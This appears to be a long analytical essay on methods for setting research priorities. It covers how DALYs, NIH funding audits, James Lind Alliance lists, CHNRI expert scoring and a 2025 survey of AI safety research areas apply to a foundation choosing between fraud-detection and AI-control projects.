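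Compared with DALYs, the scorecard moves the value judgements from the start of the process to the end. The DALY weights come from survey answers by about 30,000 people who didn't know which programme would benefit, whereas the scorecard's weights come from an official who is comparing two specific products and may already prefer one. But the official can see what is at stake in the particular case, which the survey respondents could not. A sensible compromise for a foundation would be to use DALYs or dollars where the harm is mainly to health or money, and to list privacy, discrimination and political harm beside the total without converting them.

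### Harms without a record

All these methods start from something that has happened, or from a product whose effects we can estimate from experience. A harm that has not occurred has no recorded burden, so loss of control over AI scores zero whether its true probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Recent incidents don't change this much. For example, the Medicare intrusion adds no DALYs because it made nobody ill.

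Health has a milder version of the problem. Measles causes very little illness in a country where nearly everyone has had the vaccine, and a minister who looked only at the current burden might cut the vaccination budget. Officials know the vaccine is still needed because they have records from before it existed and from places without it. They also have projections of future burden, which mostly extend the trends of known diseases. Researchers have no earlier period or other country from which to learn what uncontrolled AI would do.

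The expected burden of a speculative harm can be calculated by multiplying its probability by the DALYs it would cause. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people with an average of 40 years remaining would cause 320 billion DALYs. The expected burden is 320 million DALYs if the probability is one in a thousand, and 320,000 if it is one in a million. DALYs can express a harm of this size, but the result depends almost entirely on a probability that burden studies cannot supply.

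DALYs also leave out future generations. They count years of life lost only for people who were alive and died too soon, not for people the catastrophe prevents from being born. Bostrom's main reason for caring about extinction was the loss of these generations.

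## Where research money goes, and whether formal priorities change it

Even a perfect burden figure is useful only if funders act on it. Health research funding gives some idea of how often they do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, reports its spending by disease, and researchers have compared that spending with DALYs since the 1990s.

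### NIH spending and the burden of disease

A 1999 study compared NIH spending on 29 diseases in 1996 with several measures of disease burden. DALYs predicted funding better than the other measures did, but they explained only 39% of the differences in funding between diseases (R² = 0.39). AIDS, diabetes, dementia and breast cancer received more than their DALYs implied, while peptic ulcers and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) received less.

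In 1998 Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to review how NIH set its priorities, and the institute recommended giving disease burden more weight. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison of funding with burden, using 2006 spending on 29 common conditions. Burden, measured in DALYs, explained 33% of the variance in funding, so the recommendation had no visible effect. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression received $719 million less.

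Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, extended the comparison to 46 diseases and asked what else might predict a budget. DALYs explained 29% of the variance in 2019 funding. NIH's own spending on the same diseases in 2008 explained 88%. (The simple correlation between the two years' funding was also 0.88.)

Two other audits reached opposite conclusions. In *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues got 31% for 38 disease categories and concluded that NIH allocates money in proportion to burden. In *The persistence of very low correlations*, Carter and Gevorkian got less than 3% for 27 diseases and concluded that the allocation has been inefficient for decades.

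| Audit | Year of spending | Conditions | Variance in funding that DALYs explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 study | 1996 | 29 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 2006 | 29 | 33% |
| Nimgaonkar and colleagues | 2017 | 38 | 31% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 2019 | 46 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian, without HIV/AIDS | 1996–2019 | 26 | 13% on average |
| Carter and Gevorkian, with HIV/AIDS | 1996–2019 | 27 | under 3% |

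Much of the gap between 3% and 31% comes from choices of method, and one disease has a large effect. In 2019 HIV/AIDS received $3 billion, about 13% of what NIH spent on Ballreich's 46 diseases, but caused 0.4% of US DALYs. When Carter and Gevorkian leave out HIV/AIDS, their average rises to 13%.

They also used plain percentages, while Gillum's and Ballreich's teams took logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, going from $10 million to $100 million counts as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, so one enormous budget can't dominate the result. The scale matters even within Ballreich and colleagues' results. Their logarithmic model gives 29%, but they also report a simple correlation of 0.34 between DALYs and funding, presumably from the raw figures. Squaring that gives only 12%. The choice of diseases and years accounts for the rest of the gap.

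Diseases with larger burdens tend to get larger research budgets, a pattern that logarithms are suited to testing. In Ballreich and colleagues' logarithmic model, a disease with ten times the burden of another gets about three and a half times the money. Raw figures are better for testing whether the dollars go where the illness is, and mostly they don't. Neither analysis supports the claim that funding is proportional to burden.

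The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) uses a simpler method, dividing funding by DALYs for 59 disease areas in 2021. Heart disease, COPD, headaches, and back and neck pain had low ratios, while HIV/AIDS, Alzheimer's disease and birth defects had high ones. The committee concluded that there was "some misalignment", but spent several pages explaining why this result should be interpreted cautiously.

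### What a mismatch proves

The figures in Ballreich and colleagues' study imply that in 2019 NIH spent about $7,300 on HIV/AIDS for every DALY the disease caused in the United States, and about $22 per DALY on COPD.

People who attribute such figures to inertia and lobbying can point to how little the budgets change. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of US DALYs due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, but NIH's spending on them rose by 25%. Across all 46 diseases, the correlation between change in burden and change in funding was 0.08. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that funders were following scientific opportunity instead of burden, because the same diseases would have had to stay equally promising for eleven years. They think it more likely that many scientists and officials have built careers around particular diseases and argue for keeping the money there. Carter and Gevorkian add that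 laboratories with grants find it easier to get more of them, whatever happens to the burden of the disease they study.

The big exception was Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. NIH's spending on them rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, while their share of disease burden hardly changed. Congress had decided to spend more, which Carter and Gevorkian call a deliberate political act. They also mention that some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it.

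Ballreich and colleagues also report that burden stops being statistically significant once their model includes past funding, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model includes DALYs for both 2008 and 2019, with coefficients of −0.54 and 0.55, so in effect it estimates how funding responds to changes in burden. At face value, a disease whose burden doubled would get about 46% more money. But with only 46 diseases, the margin of error is so wide that the true response could be zero or more than proportional.

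Funding in proportion to burden is also the right target only in a special case. A fixed budget averts the most harm when the next dollar would avert the same amount on every disease. Suppose research on a disease averts *H* × *f*(*x*), where *H* is the burden and *x* is the budget. Then *H* × *f*′(*x*) should be equal across diseases. If each doubling of a budget adds the same amount to *f*, the best split is proportional to burden. If *f* instead grows with the square root of the budget, a disease with twice the burden should get four times the money, and if returns fall off very quickly, it should get less than twice as much. This assumes that *f* is the same for every disease, but some problems are more tractable than others. For example, a funder might reasonably think that getting people to stop smoking would reduce the harm from COPD more than funding another laboratory would.

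Industry paid for 58% of US medical research in 2012, according to the National Academies, so a disease that looks neglected at NIH may be well funded by drug companies. Basic science helps with many diseases and is hard to assign to any one of them. HIV/AIDS looks less overfunded when the comparison includes its burden in other countries, and its burden in the United States is low partly because the research worked. Carter and Gevorkian acknowledge that HIV research led to treatments for hepatitis C.

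So a mismatch in any one year is weak evidence of inertia. Little change over eleven years is better evidence, because tractability and other funders' spending also change in that time, yet the budgets barely shifted except in response to Congress.

The increase for Alzheimer's is the nearest thing in these audits to spending on a harm that is mostly still to come. The National Academies point out that its projected burden is higher than its current one, which may justify spending more now. Carter and Gevorkian measured current burden, so the same increase made NIH's allocation look worse. An audit of AI research against recorded harm would have this problem in an extreme form, because it would count every dollar for research on loss of control as a misallocation. (Gillum and colleagues did try projected burdens for NIH and got similar results, but diseases have trends that researchers can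 project.)

### What happened to the ranked lists

NIH had never promised to allocate funding by DALYs. Priority lists are a fairer test of formal methods because they were written to guide research.

The James Lind Alliance in Britain helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. Tatum traced 525 of these questions in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* and found that 17% had led to funded research, or 45% under a wider definition that included steps such as a funder's commissioning brief. Questions nearer the top of a list did better. It is hard to say whether 17% is good, because the study had no comparison group of questions that missed the top ten. The partnerships also publish the questions that narrowly missed, and comparing those ranked eleventh with those ranked tenth would show much more about the effect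 of making the list.

Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of the partnerships. Researchers tended to cite a question from a partnership's top-ten list to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it wasn't listed. One funder invited proposals on a listed question, but it consulted nobody from the partnership and worded the invitation so badly that no team could write a proposal to fit it.

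Funding follows a similar pattern in childhood cancer, where a James Lind Alliance partnership produced 23 priorities. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, collected details of 452 studies that British funders had supported since 2020, worth nearly £113 million. Studies worth £94 million of that total addressed the first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities received no money, including making hospital a better experience, which children themselves had ranked first.

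Better hospital food and internet access may depend more on management than on research funding, which makes some of this less damning than it looks. The study also can't show whether the list changed anything, because it has no figures from earlier years and covers a period that began when the partnership was only starting to collect people's questions. Still, all 452 studies matched at least one of the 23 priorities, so the list as a whole gave funders no reason to reject any of them.

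Only one of the follow-ups compares research before and after priorities were set. Iran's health ministry set national research priorities in 2008, and *Iran’s research prioritization* checked them against more than 5,000 registered clinical trials. About 56% of the trials on communicable diseases and 33% of those on non-communicable diseases matched a priority. The match was not significantly better in the five years the list covered than in the five years before. *Mapping the gap* found that 24% of research on emergency care in South Africa's Western Cape addressed priorities that local experts had agreed on, but it has no baseline from before those priorities were set.

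In March 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) had just finished five CHNRI expert-scoring exercises, one for each of five major causes of child deaths. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) describes how WHO invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva to look at the results. Sixteen agreed to take part, anonymously and with no obligation to fund anything.

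They saw the top ten ideas for each cause. These 50 ideas were roughly the best 5% of those the experts had scored. For each cause, they divided a hypothetical $100 among the ten ideas according to how likely their organisations were to support each one. If the experts' criteria had captured everything funders care about, each idea should have received around $10. The averages ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. With sixteen people, some of that spread is chance, but four ideas averaged well above the rest, including routine home visits to newborns and research on what stops families using oral rehydration therapy.

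In the discussion, the funders said they also cared about novelty, value for money, the standing of the research team, and whether a project complemented investments they had already made. An organisation that applies the last criterion will tend to keep funding the same things, though it may be right to do so for each individual grant.

There is at least one success. A research network for children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland published a list of priorities in 2015, and *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of them. The network is judging its own record, but it had an obvious advantage because its members chose the questions and then did the research themselves. Staley and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this. Charities that led a partnership and had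 money to spend could put the priorities into their own strategies and invite proposals on them, whereas a group with no strong sponsor lost momentum once the list was out.

A formal method seems promising for a foundation allocating its own $10 million, but a published ranking of AI research agendas seems less likely to redirect other people's budgets. It would also help to check afterwards whether the priorities led to any studies. Researchers who had set agendas for children's health research told the interviewers for *‘It's Powerful’ The impact of involving children and young people* that they had hardly tracked this.

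### How AI research divides

To repeat the NIH comparison for AI, a researcher would need figures for the burden of each harm, which the incident databases can't supply, and a breakdown of spending by topic. The best recent counts cover papers rather than spending.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. "Ethics" meant research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "Safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The other two classes were general work on reliability and everything else. A second pass removed papers in which the ethical or safety concern was incidental.

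| | 2020 | 2025 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 2,182 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 4,226 |

On these definitions safety overtook ethics in 2025, but the result depends heavily on the definitions. Over roughly the same years, Roytburg and Miller classified 44.6% of papers as safety, 45.9% as ethics and the rest as mixed. They used keyword lists, with 114 terms for safety and 102 for ethics, and counted work on robustness and explainability as safety, while Silva puts it elsewhere. They also lacked the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, so they missed part of the year in which Silva's safety count more than doubled.

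Neither division matches the one between present and speculative harms. Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. A method for stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, for example, could prevent harm now or in ten years. Only 28 papers are mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Papers on speculative harm make up 0.4% of the combined safety and ethics total if only those 28 count, and 34% if all the safety papers do.

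The low figure is surely an underestimate, because Silva counted only papers from the main programmes of academic conferences, and much of the work on catastrophic risk appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left these sources out of their review, and they recommend that future reviews include them. Still, a foundation that funded "safety" in the proportions found at these conferences would pay for very little research on AI agents escaping control.

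It would also fund very little research on present harms to particular groups. Silva focuses mainly on racism against Black people, and of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names a Black community. Silva concedes that this is partly because the definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics. But the definitions don't fully explain the result, because only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race, across all classes, have abstracts that describe the harm in terms of safety.

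Silva attributes the rise of AI safety partly to "political and monetary influence". The counts are compatible with that but can't confirm it, because they don't measure spending. A paper may take one philosopher a few weeks or require a large computing bill, and companies fund a lot of research without awarding grants. Bish and colleagues' method would work for AI. Investigators would ask every funder for its list of projects, read the abstracts, assign each project to one or more harms, and have a second person check a sample. They would also need company budgets, and they would have to decide in advance how to classify interpretability, because putting it all under one heading could determine the result.

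### Public attention and research money

Roytburg and Miller list talent, funding and attention as the resources that talk of catastrophe is claimed to divert from present harms. Experimenters have tested the claim for attention, and their results weigh against it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes were.

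The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines people had read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

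One result did suggest that the existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi ran a third experiment with 4,800 new participants and found ratings 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. A calculation from the reported p-value rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points in that experiment. The earlier drop was probably due to chance, or at least much larger than the real effect.

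These experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a larger effect. People also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas spending more of a fixed budget on one harm leaves less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open what happens to funding and institutional agendas.

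A handful of wealthy donors might move their money while public opinion stays the same. Or public concern might grow for both kinds of harm and enlarge the total budget, so that neither loses funding. Silva's counts fit the second possibility slightly better. Ethics grew from 4.6% of all papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, even as safety grew much faster, although the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the general machine-learning and language conferences. Nobody knows what the ethics share would have been if safety had stayed small.

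Grant records could get closer to an answer, but a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that the release of ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and worry about extinction, and it may well have increased grants for research on present harms too. A better test would track funders that opened programmes on catastrophic risk alongside similar funders that did not. If only the first group then cut grants for work on fraud or discrimination, Hanna and Bender's side would have good evidence that the money had moved.

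## Expert scoring of research ideas

Expert scoring compares individual projects, whereas burden figures compare diseases or types of harm. This matters because a foundation funds projects, and there may be no good project for the largest problem.

Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the development of the best-known version, the CHNRI method, from 2005 with World Bank funding. *Ideometrics* counts more than 200 published exercises. Rudan and his co-authors have also produced most of the evidence on how well the method performs, and they sometimes describe the results too favorably.

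### How the CHNRI method works

Rudan, Gibson and colleagues (2008), in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*, describe the procedure step by step. A small team of managers representing the funder first defines the context. This covers the population whose health should improve, the burden to reduce, the geographic area, when results should arrive and how much risk the funder will accept.

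For AI, this step could determine much of the outcome before any expert scored an idea. Under the guidelines, all health research should aim to reduce the *existing* burden of disease. If the foundation's managers copied that wording, they would exclude the control team, because loss of control has no existing burden. They would also have to decide whether the population includes people not yet born.

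The managers then choose criteria. The standard five are:

- *Answerability*: whether a study could reach its stated endpoints and get ethical approval.
- *Effectiveness*: whether the resulting intervention would work, judging by existing evidence.
- *Deliverability*: whether people in the setting could deliver, afford and sustain it.
- *Maximum potential for burden reduction*: how large a share of the burden it could remove.
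- *Equity*: whether it would help the underprivileged most.

The first four cover much the same ground as the foundation's formula, and equity is an addition.

Next, the managers ask experts for ideas. A review by Rudan and colleagues reports that across the first 50 exercises, more than 3,000 people sent in about 10,000 ideas, over half of them duplicates. For each exercise, a few managers merge the ideas into a list of 200 or fewer. This gives them some influence over the result, because an idea's breadth and wording can affect its score.

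Each expert then scores the list without seeing anyone else's answers (unlike the members of a Delphi panel). Each criterion has three yes/no questions. A yes earns 1 point and a no earns 0. An expert who knows the subject but can't decide enters 0.5, and one who doesn't know enough leaves a blank. The score for a criterion is the total points divided by the number of answers, ignoring blanks.

Suppose three experts assess the answerability of the control project. On the first question they answer yes, yes and no. On the second, one is undecided, one says no and one leaves it blank. On the third they answer yes, no and undecided. That makes 4 points from 8 answers, a score of 50%.

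The overall research priority score is an average of the criterion scores:

RPS = (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*₅*S*₅) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅)

Each *S* is a criterion score and each *w* is its weight. Most exercises weight the criteria equally. The guidelines also let outside stakeholders, including members of the public, set the weights, but only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved such stakeholders.

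Rudan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of "collective optimism", which is accurate because it is not the probability that an idea will work. If every expert gives an idea a 60% chance of working, they may all answer yes, and the idea scores 100. If they all give it a 40% chance, it may score 0.

Finally, the managers check how far the experts agreed. The guidelines recommend kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Later exercises, including *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies*, instead use *average expert agreement*, which is the share of scorers who gave the most common answer, averaged over the questions. This measure adds little information about the top-ranked ideas, since an idea that gets 95% yes answers must also have about 95% agreement. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* nevertheless cites high agreement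 on its top ideas as a reassuring sign. Agreement is more informative about ideas in the middle, where a score of 50 can mean either that everyone is undecided or that half the experts are enthusiastic and half think the idea is worthless.

### A ceiling on the size of the harm

Suppose 50 experts score the foundation's two proposals and produce these invented results.

| Criterion | Fraud detection | Control of AI agents |
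|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 90 | 50 |
| Effectiveness | 80 | 50 |
| Deliverability | 80 | 50 |
| Burden reduction | 40 | 95 |
| Equity | 80 | 55 |
| Priority score, equal weights | 74 | 60 |

Fraud detection scores 14 points higher than the control project. Banks have records of past fraud that a team can use to test its detector, which helps its score on the first three criteria. The control project scores well only on burden reduction, because nearly all the experts think success would avert a great deal of harm.

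With equal weights, burden reduction can contribute at most 20 of the 100 points. A perfect 100 on that criterion would raise the control project's total only from 60 to 61. If the fraud detection project scored zero on it, that project would still lead by 66 to 61. The method would then rank fraud detection first even though all the experts thought it could remove hardly any of the burden.

The questions also cap how high an idea can score. In the guidelines' example, experts say whether success could remove at least 5%, 10%, and 15% of the burden, so an idea that could remove 90% scores no higher than one that could remove 15%.

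These are also percentages of whatever burden the managers have chosen. That works well for childhood diarrhoea, where every idea addresses the same deaths. Most CHNRI exercises stay within one area of health, and only 3 of the first 50 covered illness and death from all causes. The method works badly across AI harms if the experts take each percentage to refer to the harm the project addresses, because removing 15% of fraud losses would then get the same three yes answers as removing 15% of the expected losses from a global catastrophe.

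The foundation's invented figures from earlier show how much information this discards. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 4%, the expected harm from loss of control is $4 trillion, 200 times the $20 billion for fraud, but the corresponding scores in the table are 95 and 40. Multiplying the criterion scores instead of averaging them wouldn't fix this, because 95 is still only 2.4 times 40.

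Weighting the criteria can help the control project a little. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, burden reduction needs about 36% of the total for the control project to match fraud detection. The example in the guidelines gives burden reduction 30%, equity 25% and the other three criteria 15% each, and fraud detection still scores higher, by 69.5 to 64.8.

The guidelines also let stakeholders set a minimum score for each criterion, and any idea that falls below one drops out. In their example, the minimum for equity is 60. The control project scores 55, so it would drop out however much harm it might prevent. Its score is low partly because one of the equity questions is whether the burden falls mainly on the underprivileged. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, a conscientious expert would have to answer no.

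The managers can change all of this, and two-thirds of the first 50 exercises departed from the standard criteria. The number of criteria ranged from 3 to 13, and 11 exercises left out burden reduction. If all criteria were weighted equally, burden reduction would supply 33 of the 100 points in an exercise with three criteria and fewer than 8 in one with 13. A funder who cares about the size of a harm should therefore read the list of criteria before the ranking.

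Some ceiling is reasonable, because without one the idea that addresses the largest imagined disaster would score highest even if the evidence for that disaster were thin. (This problem with unbounded expected value belongs under decision models for deep uncertainty.) Research that will probably fail also deserves a lower score. But the standard method sets the ceiling at 15% of the burden and 20 points for convenience, and nobody designed those limits for comparing fraud with extinction. The foundation would do better to score ideas separately within each type of harm and compare the sizes of the harms openly.

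It should also ignore the guidelines' advice to choose the set of projects with the largest total score that the budget allows. Under that rule, two $5 million projects that score 40 each would be chosen over one $10 million project that scores 75. A score is a percentage of yes answers, so adding two scores doesn't give an amount of harm averted. It is safer to use the method as Rudan describes it in a later article, where he says that it gives funders information about the strengths and weaknesses of each idea and isn't meant to decide where they invest.

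### Stable rankings and accurate rankings

Rudan and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on who happens to take part, using an exercise on newborn health in which 91 people had scored 205 ideas. They drew random groups of 15 to 90 from these people, with 1,000 groups of each size, and the same person could appear in a group more than once. They then compared each group's top 20 ideas with the top 20 from the full exercise.

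| Size of group | Typical overlap with the full top 20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Chance alone would give an overlap of about 2. Across all 205 ideas, the typical correlation with the full ranking reached 0.95 in groups of 45 scorers. The usual advice that 45 to 55 scorers are enough comes from this result.

The researchers counted a top 20 as stable if at least 15 ideas matched, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. A quarter of the list can still change, which matters for projects ranked near the cutoff. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, goes further, saying that beyond 45 to 55 scorers, adding even hundreds more experts can't significantly change the ranking. The experiment can't show that, because every group came from the same 91 people, though Rudan mentions that an independent group has since replicated the finding. Many exercises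 have had fewer scorers than recommended. The five WHO exercises on child deaths, whose results the sixteen funders discussed in Geneva, had between 13 and 45 each.

Scores also depend on who takes part. In the newborn exercise, the 61 researchers and the 30 scorers from other backgrounds, such as policy makers and health practitioners, shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas. Some of that difference is chance, since 30 people is a small group. Scorers in low- and middle-income countries were also more optimistic than those in rich countries, with median scores of 54 against 32 for burden reduction and 72 against 48 for equity.

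A stable ranking can still be wrong, because adding experts removes only the errors that differ from one person to the next. If the experts judge independently, the expected squared error of their average is:

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Here *b* is the error that the experts share, *σ* is the spread of their individual errors and *n* is the number of experts. Suppose the experts overrate an idea by 20 points on average, with a spread of 30 points. Going from 15 experts to 55 reduces the random part of the error from about 8 points to 4, but the shared error stays at 20 points however many experts score the idea.

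Experts in AI safety are likely to share errors. Researchers who work on loss of control read many of the same papers, and people who found the problem unconvincing mostly chose other careers. Fraud researchers presumably self-selected in a similar way.

It is nearly impossible to check directly whether a ranking is accurate. Rudan and colleagues point out that low-ranked ideas seldom get funding, so nobody learns how they would have turned out. They tested knowledge instead, giving about 170 second-year medical students 30 quiz questions with numerical answers, ten each on first-year medicine, general knowledge and astronomy. They used the median answer as the group's answer.

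Rudan (2025) concludes that groups are accurate within their own area of expertise. The astronomy results fit that conclusion. For example, the students' median estimate of the distance to Sirius was 6,900 light-years, while the actual distance is about 9. Their answers to the first five medical questions, including the number of bones in the human body, were mostly exact or very close.

But the other medical answers were much worse. The median for the number of bases in the human genome was 128 times too low, and the median for the number of red blood cells in a millilitre of blood was 576 times too low. On the researchers' own measure of total error, on which lower is better, the group scored 725 for medicine and only 38 for general knowledge. (The answer key was also wrong. It gave five million red cells per millilitre, but that is roughly the number in a microlitre, which is a thousand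 times smaller.)

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a group does well on questions when enough of its members know something about them. People in the right profession don't necessarily have that knowledge. In the test most like CHNRI scoring, students answered yes-or-no questions about whether one celebrity was older than another, and the majority was right about 18 of 20 pairs.

AI researchers know a lot about how current models behave, so they can probably judge whether a proposed study of agents is feasible. But they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. On that question they are more like students guessing the distance to Sirius, and a panel of 55 might give a very stable answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

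### How the horizon changes the ranking

Of the first 50 exercises, 37 used a ten-year horizon, 10 used a shorter one and 3 used a longer one. *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015*, one of the five WHO exercises from 2009, used a horizon of about six years. All five WHO exercises mainly favoured research on health policy and systems, which concerns how to get existing treatments to more people.

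Rudan and colleagues say in their review that such delivery research often ranked highest, partly because of the short horizon. Discovery research scored well when the horizon was longer than ten years and few effective treatments existed.

For example, suppose a delivery study takes 3 years and then averts one unit of harm a year, while a discovery project takes 12 years and then averts ten units a year.

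| Horizon | Harm averted by delivery study | Harm averted by discovery project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 0 |
| 13 years | 10 | 10 |
| 20 years | 17 | 80 |

The choice of 10 or 20 years reverses the ranking, although nothing about the two projects has changed.

The evidence from real exercises is weaker than the arithmetic. Three long-horizon exercises are too few for a comparison, and they differed from the others in subject as well as horizon. Rudan and colleagues' example, a dementia exercise published in 2016, has a target date of 2025 in its title, only nine years later. The lack of good treatments for dementia may explain the participants' interest in discovery better than the horizon does.

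Whether a ten-year horizon counts against the control project would depend on when an expert expects AI agents to become dangerous. Someone who expects this within five years would find ten years long enough, while someone who expects it in forty would give the project almost no credit. The scores would therefore depend on the experts' forecasts as well as the research, and the managers should ask for those forecasts separately.

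Rudan and colleagues also found that where a health problem was poorly understood, the top priority was usually to measure it and identify its causes. By that precedent, a CHNRI exercise on present AI harms might well begin with something like a population survey of fraud victims, since the incident databases contain little information about burden.

### Experts who score their own ideas

In a typical CHNRI exercise, the people who submit the ideas also score them. Rudan and colleagues argue that no individual can have much influence. With 50 scorers, someone who answers yes to every question about their own idea, when the honest answer is no, raises its score by only 2 points.

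Interests that many scorers share are harder to dilute. Suppose the foundation invites 30 fraud researchers and 20 control researchers, and everyone scores the project from their own field at 85 and the other at 65. Fraud detection then averages 77 and control averages 73. With 20 fraud researchers and 30 control researchers, the averages are reversed. This can happen even if everyone scores honestly, because people often choose a field after concluding that it matters.

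Low response rates make the mix of participants harder to control. Typically, 30% to 70% of the people invited to an exercise take part, but in *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, only 74 of the 348 experts approached sent in ideas. Organisers rarely know how those who declined would have answered.

One remedy is to invite scorers from outside the field. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* recruited its 52 scorers from a general society for global health, partly because specialists in the new disease might have known little about poorer countries. Outsiders have less to gain from the result, but the quiz suggests that they may also know too little to judge the details. The foundation could let outsiders score burden and equity and leave answerability to specialists. It could also bar people from scoring their own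 proposals, which would be easy because scorers can leave blanks.

### The 2025 survey of AI research priorities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has run the closest equivalent in AI safety to a CHNRI exercise. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them, about one in ten, did so.

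The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each research area on a scale from 1 to 5. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The *tractability* statement was that about $10 million of additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

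The tractability question suits the foundation well because it concerns an additional grant of exactly the size the foundation plans to make. The standard CHNRI criteria include neither a project's cost nor other funders' current spending on the subject.

Some of the results bear directly on the control team's proposal. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Research area | Rank | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
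|---|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Tests for deception and related behaviour | 3 | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Agent oversight | 4 | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Control mechanisms for models that may be untrustworthy | 15 | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
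| Access control | 44 | 13.06 | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Verifiable AI architectures | 45 | 13.06 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) |
| Stopping self-exfiltration | 58 | 11.00 | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, which includes forecasting what new abilities AI models will gain as they get bigger, and only four rated its tractability. If one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had chosen 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as directional, and that they had hoped for more than 53 responses. Agent oversight's fourth place is more reliable because nine people rated it and they largely agreed.

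A project to keep AI agents from escaping their operators could fit under agent oversight (ranked 4th), control mechanisms (15th) or self-exfiltration (58th), in which a model copies itself to outside computers. The team could describe much the same work under any of the three, and would do best to choose agent oversight because it ranks highest.

Another weakness of the IAPS survey is that respondents rated only areas in the categories they selected as matching their expertise. The ranking therefore compares, for example, scaling researchers' ratings of scaling with security researchers' ratings of security. If one group rates more generously than another, its areas move up the list. CHNRI exercises mostly avoid this problem because everyone can score every idea, so generous scorers raise all the scores together.

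Self-interest is a particular concern because the invitation list began with people who were first author on papers the organisers had cited as examples of work in each area. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. Some evidently did not, since the three people who rated research on the mathematics of optimisation gave it an average of 2 out of 5 for importance. That area came last of the 76 in the final ranking.

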